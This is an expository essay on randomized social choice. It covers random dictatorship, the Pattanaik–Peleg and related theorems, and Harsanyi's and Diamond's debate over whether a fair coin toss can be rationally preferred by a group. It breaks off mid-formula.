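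Sensible individuals can violate Luce's axiom in the same way. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) borrow an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky in which someone is torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome and tosses a coin. This person would certainly prefer the Paris trip with a one-dollar discount to the full-price one, but the discount doesn't settle the choice between Paris and Rome. With all three trips on offer, they should never choose the full-price Paris trip, although they had an even chance of choosing it over Rome when those were the only two options. Random dictatorship would produce the same probabilities for a group of one Paris lover and one Rome lover, so violating Luce's axiom is only a weak objection to the rule.

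### A group is not one person

A more basic objection to calling random dictatorship rational is that stochastic rationalizability describes a population of rational people, which need not behave like a single rational person. Ok and Tserenjigmid imagine a politician who, whenever asked for an opinion, answers as a staunch republican or as a socialist with equal probability. This politician fits the random utility model perfectly, but most people would call the behaviour inconsistent.

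Probabilities can be rationalizable even if the population that produced them is not rational. In Caliari and Petri's version of the diner example, half of the customers order chicken when the only other option is steak, but steak when frogs' legs are also on the menu. The other half do the reverse. Everyone prefers chicken or steak to frogs' legs. The totals are the same as if half the customers always ranked chicken first and steak second, and the other half always ranked steak first and chicken second. But if the split between those two rankings were 51 to 49, at least 2 per cent of the customers would have to choose consistently.

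Ok and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter test for individuals. For a given threshold between 0 and 1, an option is *choosable* on a menu if its probability of being chosen is at least that fraction of the most likely option's. The person passes at that threshold if a single transitive preference explains the choosable options on every menu, meaning they are exactly the options to which the person prefers nothing else on the menu. This preference may leave some options uncompared. The person's score is the share of thresholds at which they pass.

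If we treat Ann and Bob's coin toss as the behaviour of one person, it gets the lowest possible score. On every menu of two options, each option has probability 1/2, so both are choosable at every threshold. No option is preferred to c, so c should be choosable when all three are available. But c then has probability zero, so the coin toss fails the test at every threshold.

Giving Ann a weight of 90 per cent raises the score to 8/9. Bob's choices are then only one ninth as likely as Ann's, so at any threshold above 1/9 only her choices count, and these are consistent. Giving her all the weight raises the score to 1. By this measure, Ann and Bob look more rational when they share the decision less fairly. Condorcet's circle scores 1/2, because every option on every menu counts at thresholds up to 1/2, while above that the majority cycle makes the choices inconsistent.

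This test is meant for individuals. Ok and Tserenjigmid say the question of whether a society as a whole is rational is not of great interest. They cite the economist James Buchanan, who argued in 1954 that the question is meaningless because a society is not an organic entity. If Buchanan is right, we can't criticize Ann and Bob for the low score or praise their coin toss as rational.

Following Arrow, Sprumont defends rationalizability by arguing that rational members will keep taking part only if the group's decisions are "reasonably consistent across agendas" (menus). This defence does not depend on treating the group as a person. He gives regularity as an example of the consistency members can ask for.

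When someone else controls the menu, members have a good reason to care whether adding options can raise another option's chances. Under the proportional Borda rule, a chair who likes option 2 can give it a one in three chance against a unanimous favourite by adding an option that everyone ranks last. Under random dictatorship, the chair cannot improve any option's chances by adding others. She can reduce an option's chances only by adding one that its supporters like better, and those supporters have no reason to complain.

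This reply seems to me the right way to understand the standard, but it concedes a good deal.

This defence of random choice gives up the claim that the group has a single coherent aim. Ann and Bob's coin toss would still be erratic if one person were making the choices. It is acceptable because two people with stable, opposed aims have an equal claim to decide. Whether such a group may prefer a coin toss to each of its possible results is a separate question for expected utility theory.

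The reply also leaves open whether the group's choices depend on its members' preferences. Choosing from every menu with equal probabilities is stochastically rationalizable, because it is equivalent to drawing a ranking uniformly from all possible rankings and choosing the highest-ranked option on the menu. But a group that chose this way would pick an option that everyone likes least as often as one that everyone likes best. Ruling this out requires a Pareto condition, and combining one with regularity leads back to random dictatorship.

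## How Pareto and consistency across menus lead to random dictatorship

Gibbard derived random dictatorship from the requirement that nobody can gain by lying. Other economists reached the same rule while assuming that everyone's true ranking is known. They started from Arrow's theorem, which says that a group has no acceptable way to combine its members' rankings into one, and asked what changes if the group may draw its ranking by lot.

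### The power of a coalition

*Preference aggregation with randomized social orderings* (Barberà and Sonnenschein, 1978) studies rules that turn every profile into a probability distribution over rankings, from which the group draws one. It keeps two of Arrow's conditions. If everyone prefers x to y, every ranking the group might draw must put x above y. The probability of drawing a ranking with x above y may depend only on which members prefer x to y.

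Suppose the members of a coalition K prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. The *power* of K, written w(K), is the probability that the drawn ranking puts x above y. With at least three options, this probability is the same for every pair.

Sanver and Selçuk (2007), in *Sophisticated Preference Aggregation*, prove a more general version of this using profiles like the following. The members of K rank the options in the order a, b, c, and the others rank them b, c, a. Everyone prefers b to c, so every drawn ranking puts b above c, and any that puts a above b also puts a above c. The drawn ranking is therefore at least as likely to put a above c as to put a above b. Exchanging b and c in the profile gives the reverse inequality, so K has the same probability of getting its way on both pairs. Similar profiles extend this equality to all the other pairs.

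Since one side must prevail, the power of K and the power of everyone outside K add up to one. Condorcet's circle puts a further limit on the powers of smaller coalitions. Suppose the group splits into coalitions K, L and R, where K ranks the options a, b, c, L ranks them b, c, a, and R ranks them c, a, b. K and L both prefer b to c. Any ranking with b above c must also have a above c or b above a, because c above a and a above b would put c above b. Only K prefers a to c, and only L prefers b to a. So the power of K and L as a single coalition is at most w(K) + w(L).

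This protects minorities. If a rule treats all n members alike, a lone dissenter must prevail at least 1/n of the time, because the members' chances of prevailing alone must add up to at least one. In a group of three, a majority of two can therefore prevail at most two thirds of the time.

The limit depends on drawing a whole ranking. Sanver and Selçuk let the group assign each pair of options two weights that add up to one, and these weights need not come from a distribution over rankings. Their only consistency condition is that if x has full weight against y, then x does at least as well against any third option as y does. In a group of three, an option that two members prefer to another could then get a weight of 0.9 against it. On Condorcet's circle, this gives "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" a weight of 0.9 each, a stronger cycle than any lottery over rankings can produce.

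### When powers add up

The powers may still not correspond to any system of fixed weights. With five or fewer options, there are always two rankings that agree on exactly the pairs on which the whole group agrees. For Condorcet's circle, these can be a, b, c and its reverse. If the group tosses a fair coin between two such rankings, every disputed pair has even odds. In a group of three, any two members together then have a power of 1/2, the same as each has alone.

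McLennan (1980), in *Randomized preference aggregation*, showed that with at least six options the powers must add up. The following profile shows why six are enough:

| Coalition | Ranking |
|---|---|
| K | y, z, a, x, b, c |
| L | x, z, b, y, a, c |
| R | x, y, c, z, a, b |

Only K prefers a to x, only L prefers b to y, and only R prefers c to z. No ranking the group might draw can match the preferences of two of these coalitions on these pairs. A ranking with a above x and b above y would be circular, because everyone prefers x to b and y to a. The same is true of the other two combinations. The three powers therefore add up to at most one. Since the power of R is one minus the joint power of K and L, the joint power is at least w(K) + w(L). By the earlier argument from Condorcet's circle, it is also at most w(K) + w(L), so the two are equal.

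Each member therefore has a fixed weight, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' weights. Nandeibam (2003), in *A reexamination of additivity of power in randomized social preference*, derived this additivity from conditions closer to those in Arrow's 1951 book. He replaced the Pareto condition with a monotonicity condition and nonimposition, which forbids results that hold whatever the members want.

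Additive powers determine the choice probabilities for two options, but not for larger menus. Suppose one person ranks the options a, b, c, another ranks them c, b, a, and their weights are equal. Drawing one of the two people gives even odds on every pair, and so does drawing one of the six possible rankings with equal probability. On the full menu, the first method never selects b, while the second selects it a third of the time. Both methods satisfy the Pareto condition here because no option dominates another.

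### Pattanaik and Peleg's theorem

Pattanaik and Peleg (1986), in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, dealt with larger menus by applying their axioms to menus of every size. In their framework, members rank a fixed set of at least four options without ties, and a rule assigns a lottery to every profile of rankings and every menu taken from that set. The rule must satisfy three axioms. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the lottery over a menu to depend only on how members rank the options in that menu. Ex post efficiency must hold on every menu. Regularity requires that an option's probability not rise when the menu grows.

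Any such rule is a weighted random dictatorship on every menu smaller than the full set, with the same weights for all profiles and all these menus. If there are at least two more options than people, this also holds on the full set.

As before, the proof can begin by showing that a coalition has the same power on every pair. Regularity and ex post efficiency can replace the assumption that the group draws a ranking. Suppose K ranks the options a, b, c and the others rank them b, c, a. Everyone prefers b to c, so by ex post efficiency c has probability zero on the menu {a, b, c}. By regularity, neither a nor b can have a higher probability there than on {a, b}. Their probabilities add up to one on both menus, so a has probability w(K) on both. By regularity, a then has probability at least w(K) on {a, c}.

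Take a menu M, an option x in M, and an option d outside M. Let K be the members who rank x first among the options in M. Independence allows us to move d anywhere in the rankings without affecting the lottery over M, so let the members of K rank d just below x, and let everyone else rank d first. Everyone then prefers d to every option in M except x. If d joins the menu, only x and d can win, and x wins with probability w(K), just as it would against d alone. Removing d cannot lower the probability of x, so x wins on M with probability at least w(K).

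In Condorcet's circle, with d as the fourth option, this means that option a must have a probability of at least w(K), b at least w(L) and c at least w(R). Option a also can't have more than w(K), because K alone prefers a to c, and adding b to the menu of a and c cannot raise a's probability. Similar comparisons limit b to w(L) and c to w(R). The three powers therefore add up to one. It follows that the combined power of separate coalitions is the sum of their powers, so each member has a fixed weight. On any menu that leaves out at least one option, every option has at least the combined weight of the members who rank it first. Those weights add up to one, so no option can have more.

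This argument requires a spare option, and the full set has none. Suppose there are four options and three people whose favourites are a, b and c, and all three rank d second. Uniform random dictatorship gives d no chance on the full menu. But if one of the favourites is missing, its supporter switches to d, and d's probability rises to 1/3. Regularity therefore allows d a probability of up to 1/3 on the full menu. For every profile of this kind, the group could give d a probability of 1/3 and each favourite 2/9 on the full menu, use uniform random dictatorship everywhere else, and still satisfy all three axioms.

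If there are at least two more options than people, an option can win only if somebody ranks it first. At least two options, say y and z, are nobody's favourite. With z off the menu, y is still nobody's favourite and has probability zero, and adding z back cannot raise that probability. Removing y doesn't change anyone's favourite either, so each favourite's probability on the full menu is at most its supporters' combined weight. Since these weights add up to one and only favourites can win, each favourite's probability must equal its supporters' combined weight.

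### Giving up one axiom at a time

Without regularity, the group could draw with equal probability from all the undominated options on the menu. Suppose one person ranks the options a, d, b, c and another ranks them d, c, b, a. On the menu {a, b, c}, no option dominates another, so each has a probability of 1/3. On the menu {a, b, c, d}, d dominates b and c, so the probability of a rises to 1/2. This rule also shows why the theorem needs four options. With only three options in total, the rule satisfies every axiom, but in a group of three or more it gives a single dissenter the same chance as everyone else combined.

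Without ex post efficiency, the group could ignore the members' preferences and give every option on the menu the same probability. It could also use random dictatorship nine times in ten and ignore their preferences the rest of the time.

If independence is not required, a rule can satisfy Pareto and regularity without using chance. The group computes the Borda scores of all possible options once, breaks ties alphabetically, and always chooses the available option with the highest score. An option that everyone ranks below another has a lower score, so it never wins while the other is available. The choices follow a single ranking, so they also satisfy regularity. But the rule violates independence, because whether the group prefers a to b can depend on where members rank c, even when c is not on the menu.

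The theorem also assumes that the rule must handle every possible profile. If the options lie on a line, preferences are single-peaked, and the number of members is odd, majority voting produces a consistent ranking of the options. Choosing from each menu by majority then satisfies all three axioms without a lottery. The theorem therefore doesn't commit a group to random dictatorship if the group has reason to expect such preferences.

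*Note on Randomized Social Choice and Random Dictatorships* (Nandeibam, 1994) shows that strategy-proofness can replace both independence and the condition that options outnumber people by two in this result, so that three options are enough. Gibbard's theorem helps explain this, since strategy-proofness and ex post efficiency already give random dictatorship on each menu of three or more options, though the weights may differ between menus. Regularity makes each member's weight the same on all these menus. If one member ranks x first and all the others rank y first, the probability of x is that member's weight, and it can't fall when other options are removed from the menu. Since the weights always add up to one, none of them can rise either.

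Sanver (2023), in *Uniform random dictatorship*, also needs only three options and doesn't assume strategy-proofness. He assumes that the lottery depends only on how many people rank each option first, and shows that only uniform random dictatorship satisfies both efficiency and an independence condition. *Distribution of Coalitional Power in Randomized Multi-Valued Social Choice* uses lotteries over sets of options, so the group can leave some ties unresolved. With at least four options, the axioms still give coalitions weights that add up.

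### Luce's axiom brings back a single dictator

Random dictatorship violates Luce's constant-ratio axiom, which requires the odds between two options to be the same on every menu that contains both. In *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, Pattanaik and Barrett examined how a group can choose if it must satisfy this axiom. They doubted that rationalizability was a compelling standard of rationality for choices involving chance, and found Luce's axiom more attractive as a norm for groups. They applied it only when neither option in any pair was certain to be chosen over the other, and they also required regularity.

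In their model, the members themselves choose with probabilities that satisfy both conditions. The group's probability of choosing x over y may depend only on the members' probabilities for that pair. If every member chooses x over y with probability at least t, the group must too. With at least three options and two people, the only rules that meet these requirements give the group the same member's choice probabilities on every menu, whatever the others' are.

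Averaging fails because Luce's axiom requires the odds of a over c to equal the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c. Suppose Ann's odds are 4 to 1 for a over b and even for b over c, while Bob's odds are even for a over b and 4 to 1 for b over c. Both then have odds of 4 to 1 for a over c. If the group draws Ann or Bob with equal probability, it chooses a over b and b over c 65 per cent of the time in each case. Luce's axiom then requires odds of about 3.4 to 1 for a over c, but the group's odds are 4 to 1.

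The general proof resembles Arrow's. Luce's axiom implies that if the group chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time each, it chooses x over z at least as often as the more frequent of the two. This is much stronger than any consistency random dictatorship offers, since drawing a member by lot can produce a majority cycle. Pattanaik and Barrett look for a smallest coalition that can keep the group at even odds between two options when each of its members is equally likely to choose either and everyone else is certain to choose the same one. They show that a single person can do this, and then that the group also follows that person at all other probabilities.

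So choosing by chance avoids Arrow's theorem only if the consistency condition is weak enough. Regularity, unlike Luce's axiom, allows everyone to have some weight. This is a good reason for a group to reject Luce's axiom, particularly since reasonable individuals violate it when two options are nearly the same.

### Why Pattanaik and Peleg did not call it an impossibility

Theorems of this kind are usually presented as a reason to give up one of the axioms. Pattanaik and Peleg chose not to present theirs that way, because they did not think random dictatorship was clearly undesirable, as ordinary dictatorship is. They thought it had several attractive features, some connected with intuitive ideas of fairness. They also thought rules that use chance were worth studying for their own sake, not just as a way around Arrow's theorem.

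Their theorem permits unequal weights, and one member may have all the weight, so it does not guarantee fairness by itself. But its axioms, unlike Arrow's, are compatible with equal treatment, and adding that requirement leaves only uniform random dictatorship on every menu the theorem covers.

"Impossibility" is a better description of the result for anyone who wants the group to compromise. Suppose Ann ranks three options a, c, b and Bob ranks them b, c, a. With equal weights, the axioms give c no chance. To see why, add a spare option d that Ann ranks between a and c and Bob ranks first. With d available, c would have no chance and a would have a probability of 1/2. Regularity then requires a to have at least 1/2 without d. The same argument gives b at least 1/2, which leaves nothing for c.

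Someone who wants to give c a chance can object to this step. Perhaps c should take some probability from a when c is the best compromise available, and lose it when everyone prefers something else. Adding d could then raise the probability of a, even though Ann's and Bob's preferences are consistent. But whoever controls the menu could sometimes help a by adding d. In a small group that sets its own menu, this risk may matter less than losing a good compromise, while in a legislature with a powerful chair it may matter more.

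### A planner who knows only the pairwise votes

The planner in Sprumont's paper knows only the vote shares on each pair of options, so the planner cannot draw a member's favourite. Each option in a pair must win with probability equal to its vote share, as it would under uniform random dictatorship. This gives a minority a chance proportional to its size. The planner's problem is to choose lotteries for larger menus.

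Sprumont's example of tied votes fits two populations, and there is a third of the same kind. In each, half the members hold one ranking and half hold its reverse:

| The two rankings | a against b | b against c | a against c | Random dictatorship on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and c, b, a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 on a, 1/2 on c |
| a, c, b and b, c, a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 on a, 1/2 on b |
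| b, a, c and c, a, b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 on b, 1/2 on c |

Random dictatorship excludes the option that everyone ranks second, and the planner can't tell from the votes which option that is. With three options, regularity is enough for rationalizability, so she can defend any lottery that gives no option more than 1/2.

Sprumont shows that with three options, the votes determine a unique rationalizable lottery only if one of the pairwise votes is unanimous, or if the shares for "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" add up to 2 or to 1, the most and the least that any population could produce. On Condorcet's circle they add up to 2. Each option there wins only a third of the votes against one of the others, so regularity limits its probability to 1/3. Since the three probabilities must add up to 1, the planner must give each option exactly 1/3.

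In all other cases she can average over populations that could have produced the votes. To show that she can also treat the options alike, Sprumont has her find all the smallest sets of rankings that could have produced the votes and weight them equally in the average. When every vote is tied, the smallest sets are the three pairs in the table, and the average gives each option a probability of 1/3.

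The planner also cannot make the lottery for a whole electorate the average of the lotteries for its districts, weighted by population. Suppose there are two equally large districts, and everyone in the first ranks the options a, b, c while everyone in the second ranks them c, b, a. Each district must choose its unanimous favourite, so the average is half a and half c. If the rankings are instead a, c, b and b, c, a, the average is half a and half b. The combined votes are the same in both cases, so the planner must return the same lottery. The proportional Borda rule does average across districts, but it does not select a unanimous favourite with certainty.

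A related demand also fails. It requires the probabilities for one electorate to lie between those for two others whenever each of its shares of the vote lies between theirs. An electorate that unanimously ranks the options b, a, c has shares between those of one that unanimously ranks them a, b, c and another that unanimously ranks them c, b, a. Yet the first must choose b for certain, and the other two must never choose it.

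Regularity conflicts with using only the votes about options on the menu once there are four options. Sprumont's proof starts with three options, a, b and c, that tie in every vote among themselves. Suppose a fourth option, d, gets 90 per cent of the vote against b, 90 per cent against c and 40 per cent against a. On the full menu, regularity limits the chances of b and c to 0.1 each and that of d to 0.4, so a must have a chance of at least 0.4. Regularity also means that removing d can't lower a's chance, so a must still have at least 0.4 when only a, b and c are available. But d could have lost to b or to c instead of a, with the same votes among the other three. If only those votes count, b and c must also have at least 0.4 each, and the three chances add up to at least 1.2, when they should add up to 1.

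This conflict also follows from Pattanaik and Peleg's theorem. In a group of ten, a rule that satisfied both conditions would have to be uniform random dictatorship on {a, b, c}. But Sprumont gives two ten-person profiles with identical pairwise votes. The favourites on this menu divide 4, 3 and 3 in one profile and 4, 4 and 2 in the other. Random dictatorship therefore depends on information that the pairwise votes don't contain.

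The planner can do better if she knows something about the kinds of ranking people hold. Suppose the options are a low, a medium and a high tax rate, and preferences are single-peaked. Anyone who prefers the low rate to the medium one must then like the low rate best, and anyone who prefers the high rate to the medium one must like the high rate best. If these groups make up 30 and 40 per cent of people, the remaining 30 per cent like the medium rate best, so the planner can run random dictatorship without seeing a single complete ranking.

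Sprumont extends this to a larger class of restrictions on the rankings. Each restriction allows only rankings that can be built from the bottom up in a particular way. One of two given options is placed last, then either the remaining option or another given option is placed above it, and so on. The option added at each stage may depend on which options already have a place, but not on their order. For four options, each restriction allows eight of the 24 possible rankings, and there are only two such restrictions, apart from renaming the options. One allows the single-peaked rankings. The other resembles a knockout vote in which the options meet in a fixed order.

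When everyone's ranking belongs to one of these sets, several populations may fit the pairwise votes, but random dictatorship gives the same lotteries for all of them. These lotteries also average correctly across districts and depend only on votes about options on the menu. A planner who is confident that preferences have this structure can therefore keep the ballots secret and limited to two options at a time. If she is wrong about the structure, the votes may not reveal her mistake, as the table of tied votes shows.

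## Whether a rational group can prefer a coin toss

Regularity and the other conditions on menus don't determine how a group should value a lottery against a sure outcome. Ann and Bob may each prefer a fair coin toss between a and b to a poor compromise. But a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 implies that, as a group, they can't prefer the coin toss both to a for certain and to b for certain, if the group is to handle risk as a rational individual supposedly does.

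### Harsanyi's premises

The theorem is about lotteries whose odds everyone knows. It assumes that each member ranks lotteries by expected utility. Real people often don't, but most researchers accept the assumption as an idealisation.

It assumes that the group also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function of its own. The crucial axiom behind this is *independence*. If the group considers lotteries p and q equally good, it must also be indifferent between "half a chance of p, otherwise r" and "half a chance of q, otherwise r", whatever r is. The same applies to any other odds, and to strict preferences.

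The last premise, that the group respects unanimity before the draw, connects the group's preferences to those of its members. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If someone prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the group also prefers the first.

From these premises it follows that the group's utility for a lottery p is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant:

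W(p) = α₁U₁(p) + … + αₙUₙ(p) + b.

The proof begins with unanimity, which requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. W therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a fair coin between two lotteries gives each member, and the group, an expected utility halfway between those of the two lotteries. Other odds give weighted averages. A function that preserves all such averages is a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights can all be positive because the group must prefer one lottery to another whenever some member does and no member has the opposite preference.

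The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey point out that it can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utilities is meaningful. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, the group's ranking stays the same. Harsanyi thought he had given utilitarianism a modern foundation, but Sen objected that these utilities may reflect only attitudes to risk. Someone who prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 may just dislike gambling. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, consider the dispute unresolved, since further axioms could give the utilities the meaning Harsanyi wanted.

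The premises generally contradict each other when probabilities are matters of personal judgement and members disagree about them as well as about the options. A coin toss avoids this problem because everyone agrees on the odds of a fair coin.

### The coin can only break ties

A group that follows expected utility can't prefer a coin toss to the better of its two options, however the dispute over utilitarianism is settled. For such a group, the value of a lottery is an average of the values of its options, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If a is worth 1 to the group and b is worth 0.9, a fair coin toss between them is worth 0.95, so the group should choose a. If both are worth 1, the toss is also worth 1, and the group may toss the coin or not.

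Random dictatorship is therefore among the best lotteries for such a group only if all the options it might select tie for the highest value. In Zeckhauser's 101 Club, fifty members want football, fifty want ballet and one wants a musical. Suppose each football or ballet fan values their favourite at 1, the musical at 0.1 and the other camp's favourite at 0, while the member who wants the musical values it at 1, football at 0.5 and ballet at 0. With equal weights, football is worth 50.5 to the group, ballet 50 and the musical 11, so the club should choose football for certain. Uniform random dictatorship gives ballet nearly half the probability and is worth about 49.9.

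The ballet fans thus lose their whole chance over half a unit of one person's utility. A defender of expected utility can reply that total utility is higher with football. But fifty people might understandably want a fair procedure to do more than maximize the total.

Ties matter less if the group can't compare every pair of lotteries. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) study people who consider several utility functions plausible and reserve judgement between two lotteries when those functions rank them differently. They propose that if no member considers one lottery at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either. Suppose Ann and Bob are each unsure whether the compromise c is worth 0.3 or 0.8 to them. Neither can rank c against the coin toss, which is worth 0.5, so the group must reserve judgement too.

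Kurata and Nakamura also extend Harsanyi's theorem to this setting. If there are two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way under every plausible utility function, the group must take into account some weighted sum of each combination of the members' plausible utilities. This lets a group toss a coin in more cases, since a group that can't rank c against the toss doesn't consider the toss worse. But it still can't strictly prefer the toss to both a and b. That would require the average of the utilities of a and b to be at least as high as each of them under every one of the group's utility functions, which is possible only if a and b tie.

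### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that a group may have good reason to prefer the toss even in a tie. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to one indivisible good, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The planner can give it to Ann outright or toss a coin:

| | Heads | Tails | Chances before the toss |
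|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| Toss for it | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 1/2, Bob 1/2 |

With equal weights, the total is 1 in every case, so Harsanyi's group is indifferent. Diamond preferred the toss because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

This preference violates independence for the group. Giving the good to Ann and giving it to Bob are equally good. If we mix each option half and half with giving the good to Bob, the first becomes the fair toss and the second still gives it to Bob for certain. Independence requires these to be equally good too, but the group prefers the toss.

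Diamond has to reject a principle weaker than independence. This is *statewise dominance*, the principle that the group should be indifferent between two policies if their results are equally good however the coin lands. If it lands heads, both policies have the same result. If it lands tails, the toss gives the good to Bob instead of Ann, which the group considers equally good. Even many theories that reject expected utility keep statewise dominance.

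A dislike of unequal results doesn't justify Diamond's preference, because one person ends up with everything under either policy. Equality of results can even conflict with equality of expected utilities. Mongin and Pivato give an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico in which one policy gives one person a utility of 3 and another person 1 for certain, while a second policy tosses a coin to decide who gets 4 and who gets 0. The coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 2 but leads to a more unequal result.

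People do use lotteries when claims are equal. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a sailor named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, which he considered the fairest method and a protection against partiality. Protection against partiality is compatible with expected utility, since a planner who is free to choose may choose corruptly, but fairness to people with equal claims requires Diamond's preference.

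*What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) gives jury service, random tax audits and the Vietnam draft as examples of policies that treat people equally before a draw but not after it. Democracies usually insist on equal treatment afterwards as well, for instance by charging people in identical circumstances the same income tax. These uses of random selection don't prove that preferring a coin toss is rational, but they suggest that the preference exists outside philosophy.

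However, suppose the coin lands heads and Ann wins. The planner is now about to give Ann the good outright, which the planner considered worse than tossing a coin, so she seems to have a reason to toss again. If Ann wins again, the same reasoning calls for a third toss. If it also applies when Bob wins, nobody ever gets the good.

### Harsanyi's defence

A group that follows Harsanyi's axioms doesn't have this problem. It is indifferent between stopping and tossing again, so it can stop. In a 1975 paper, Harsanyi defended expected utility for groups by arguing that rationality requires it. Sen replied that this begs the question, and he seems to be right. Diamond's example tests whether the axioms of expected utility are rational requirements for a group, so Harsanyi can't answer it by assuming that they are. He still argued in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (Harsanyi,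 1978) that such axioms are inescapable criteria for policy decisions.

Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, lists two more of Harsanyi's arguments. The first is that a lottery doesn't create equality, since one person still ends up with the good and the other doesn't. That is true, but Diamond's claim was about chances. The second is that nobody has to abide by the toss. This is more serious, because a toss that the planner feels free to ignore doesn't give Bob a real chance.

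Harsanyi also argued that even if chances mattered, nature has already provided them. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If Ann's talents give her a stronger claim, or she wins because a rule favours green eyes, he could say that Bob had the same chance of being born with those talents or green eyes.

Epstein and Segal answer that this is no reason to reject the preference for a lottery. If nature's draw counts as fair, Ann and Bob no longer have equal claims after it, so the group has no reason to hold another draw. They apply this reasoning to Harsanyi's example of redistributing genes at random, a policy most people would oppose. A group that respects nature's draw can oppose it too, whereas a utilitarian group, as Sen pointed out, would be indifferent.

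This answer doesn't tell us which past draws count. Epstein and Segal leave open when the group should start keeping track of chances, so a planner who wants to favour Ann could pick any trait she has and declare that nature has tossed the coin. It seems reasonable to count a draw only if the group had fixed what was at stake before anyone knew the result. The judge's concern about partiality supports this rule, which would normally exclude eye colour.

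### Writing unfairness into the outcome

The philosopher John Broome proposed a way for a group to prefer the toss without giving up expected utility. He thought that unfairness to Bob is part of the outcome, so Ann getting the good after a fair toss is a different outcome from Ann getting it without one. The table above treats the two as the same. Suppose the first is worth 1 to the group and the second only 0.8, and likewise for Bob. The toss then has an expected utility of 1, while giving the good to either of them outright has a utility of 0.8, so the group maximizes expected utility by choosing the toss.

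If we may always divide an outcome in two, we can make almost any pattern of choice consistent with expected utility, so the theory rules out almost nothing. Broome therefore allowed a distinction only where the difference makes it rational to prefer one outcome to the other. This restriction is sensible, but it means that we must first decide whether it is rational to care about fair chances, and we can't derive the answer from the axioms.

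The new outcomes also make Harsanyi's theorem harder to apply. If Bob is worse off because the planner treated him unfairly, his utility should include that loss, and a weighted sum of the members' utilities can still represent the group's preferences. But if unfairness is bad without being bad for anybody, the group's ranking no longer depends only on the members' utilities, and the unanimity premise fails. The theorem also assumes that the group can rank every lottery over the outcomes, including a fair toss between "Ann gets it without a toss" and "Bob gets it without a toss", which is impossible.

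Broome's approach does help with the second toss. Bradley and Stefánsson explain in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that if the planner tosses again after Ann wins but would have accepted a win for Bob, Ann's overall chance is only 1/4 and Bob's is 3/4. The second toss would make the procedure unfair to Ann, so the group has a reason to stop after the first.

This calculation depends on what the planner would have done if Bob had won. If she always tosses twice and follows the second result, their chances remain equal, so the second toss is fair but pointless. A group that cares about equal chances never has a reason to toss again, which is enough to stop the endless repetition.

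### The parent who refuses to toss again

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gave the problem its best-known form. A mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. Her daughter wins, but her son points out that their mother preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She can refuse because he already had his chance in the first toss.

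The son's argument assumes that his mother should consider only what can still happen. Decision theorists call this *consequentialism*, a narrower idea than the moral theory of that name. If she accepts it and keeps her original preferences, she is *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning she makes a plan and then abandons it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Machina instead rejected consequentialism, holding that the chance the son has already had affects what she should do now.

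Bradley and Stefánsson offer a harder case, in which the planner can gain something by ignoring the result of the toss. Suppose she can give Carol a prize worth 1, or toss a coin between Ann and Bob for a prize worth 0.99. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. But after the toss, the planner could still give Carol the larger prize. If she considers only what can still happen, she will do so whoever wins. A planner who foresees this would give Carol the prize at the start.

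They reply that a chance can benefit people even if they don't win. Switching to Carol would take that benefit away from Ann and Bob, so it can be rational for the planner to honour the result. This is convincing if Ann and Bob value the chance itself. If they value only the prize, Bob has nothing left to lose after the toss, and the case for honouring it rests on Ann's claim to what she has won.

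*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues more generally that examples of this sort can't show that such preferences are irrational. If someone cares about chances for their own sake, we can't call their later choices a failure by counting only what they end up with. That seems correct, but a drawback of the mother's position is that she must know the history of the decision, as well as her current options, to know what she should do now.

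### A group utility that rewards mixing

Epstein and Segal formalize Diamond's preference in a theorem. They keep the assumptions that members maximize expected utility and that the group respects unanimity before the draw, but replace independence for the group with two weaker conditions. Under *mixture symmetry*, if the group considers p and q equally good, it doesn't care whether it draws p with probability 1/3 and q with 2/3 or the other way round. The same holds for other odds. Under *randomization preference*, if the group considers p and q equally good but some member prefers p and another prefers q, the group strictly prefers a fair toss between them to either one.

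Given a technical continuity condition, these requirements hold exactly when some quadratic function of the members' expected utilities represents the group's ranking, rises with each member's utility, and rewards mixing between equally good lotteries. A quadratic function fits because it makes the group's utility trace a parabola as the odds between p and q change. If p and q are equally good, the parabola has the same height at both ends, so by symmetry it peaks at even odds.

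For two people with utilities u₁ and u₂, one such function is

W = k(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

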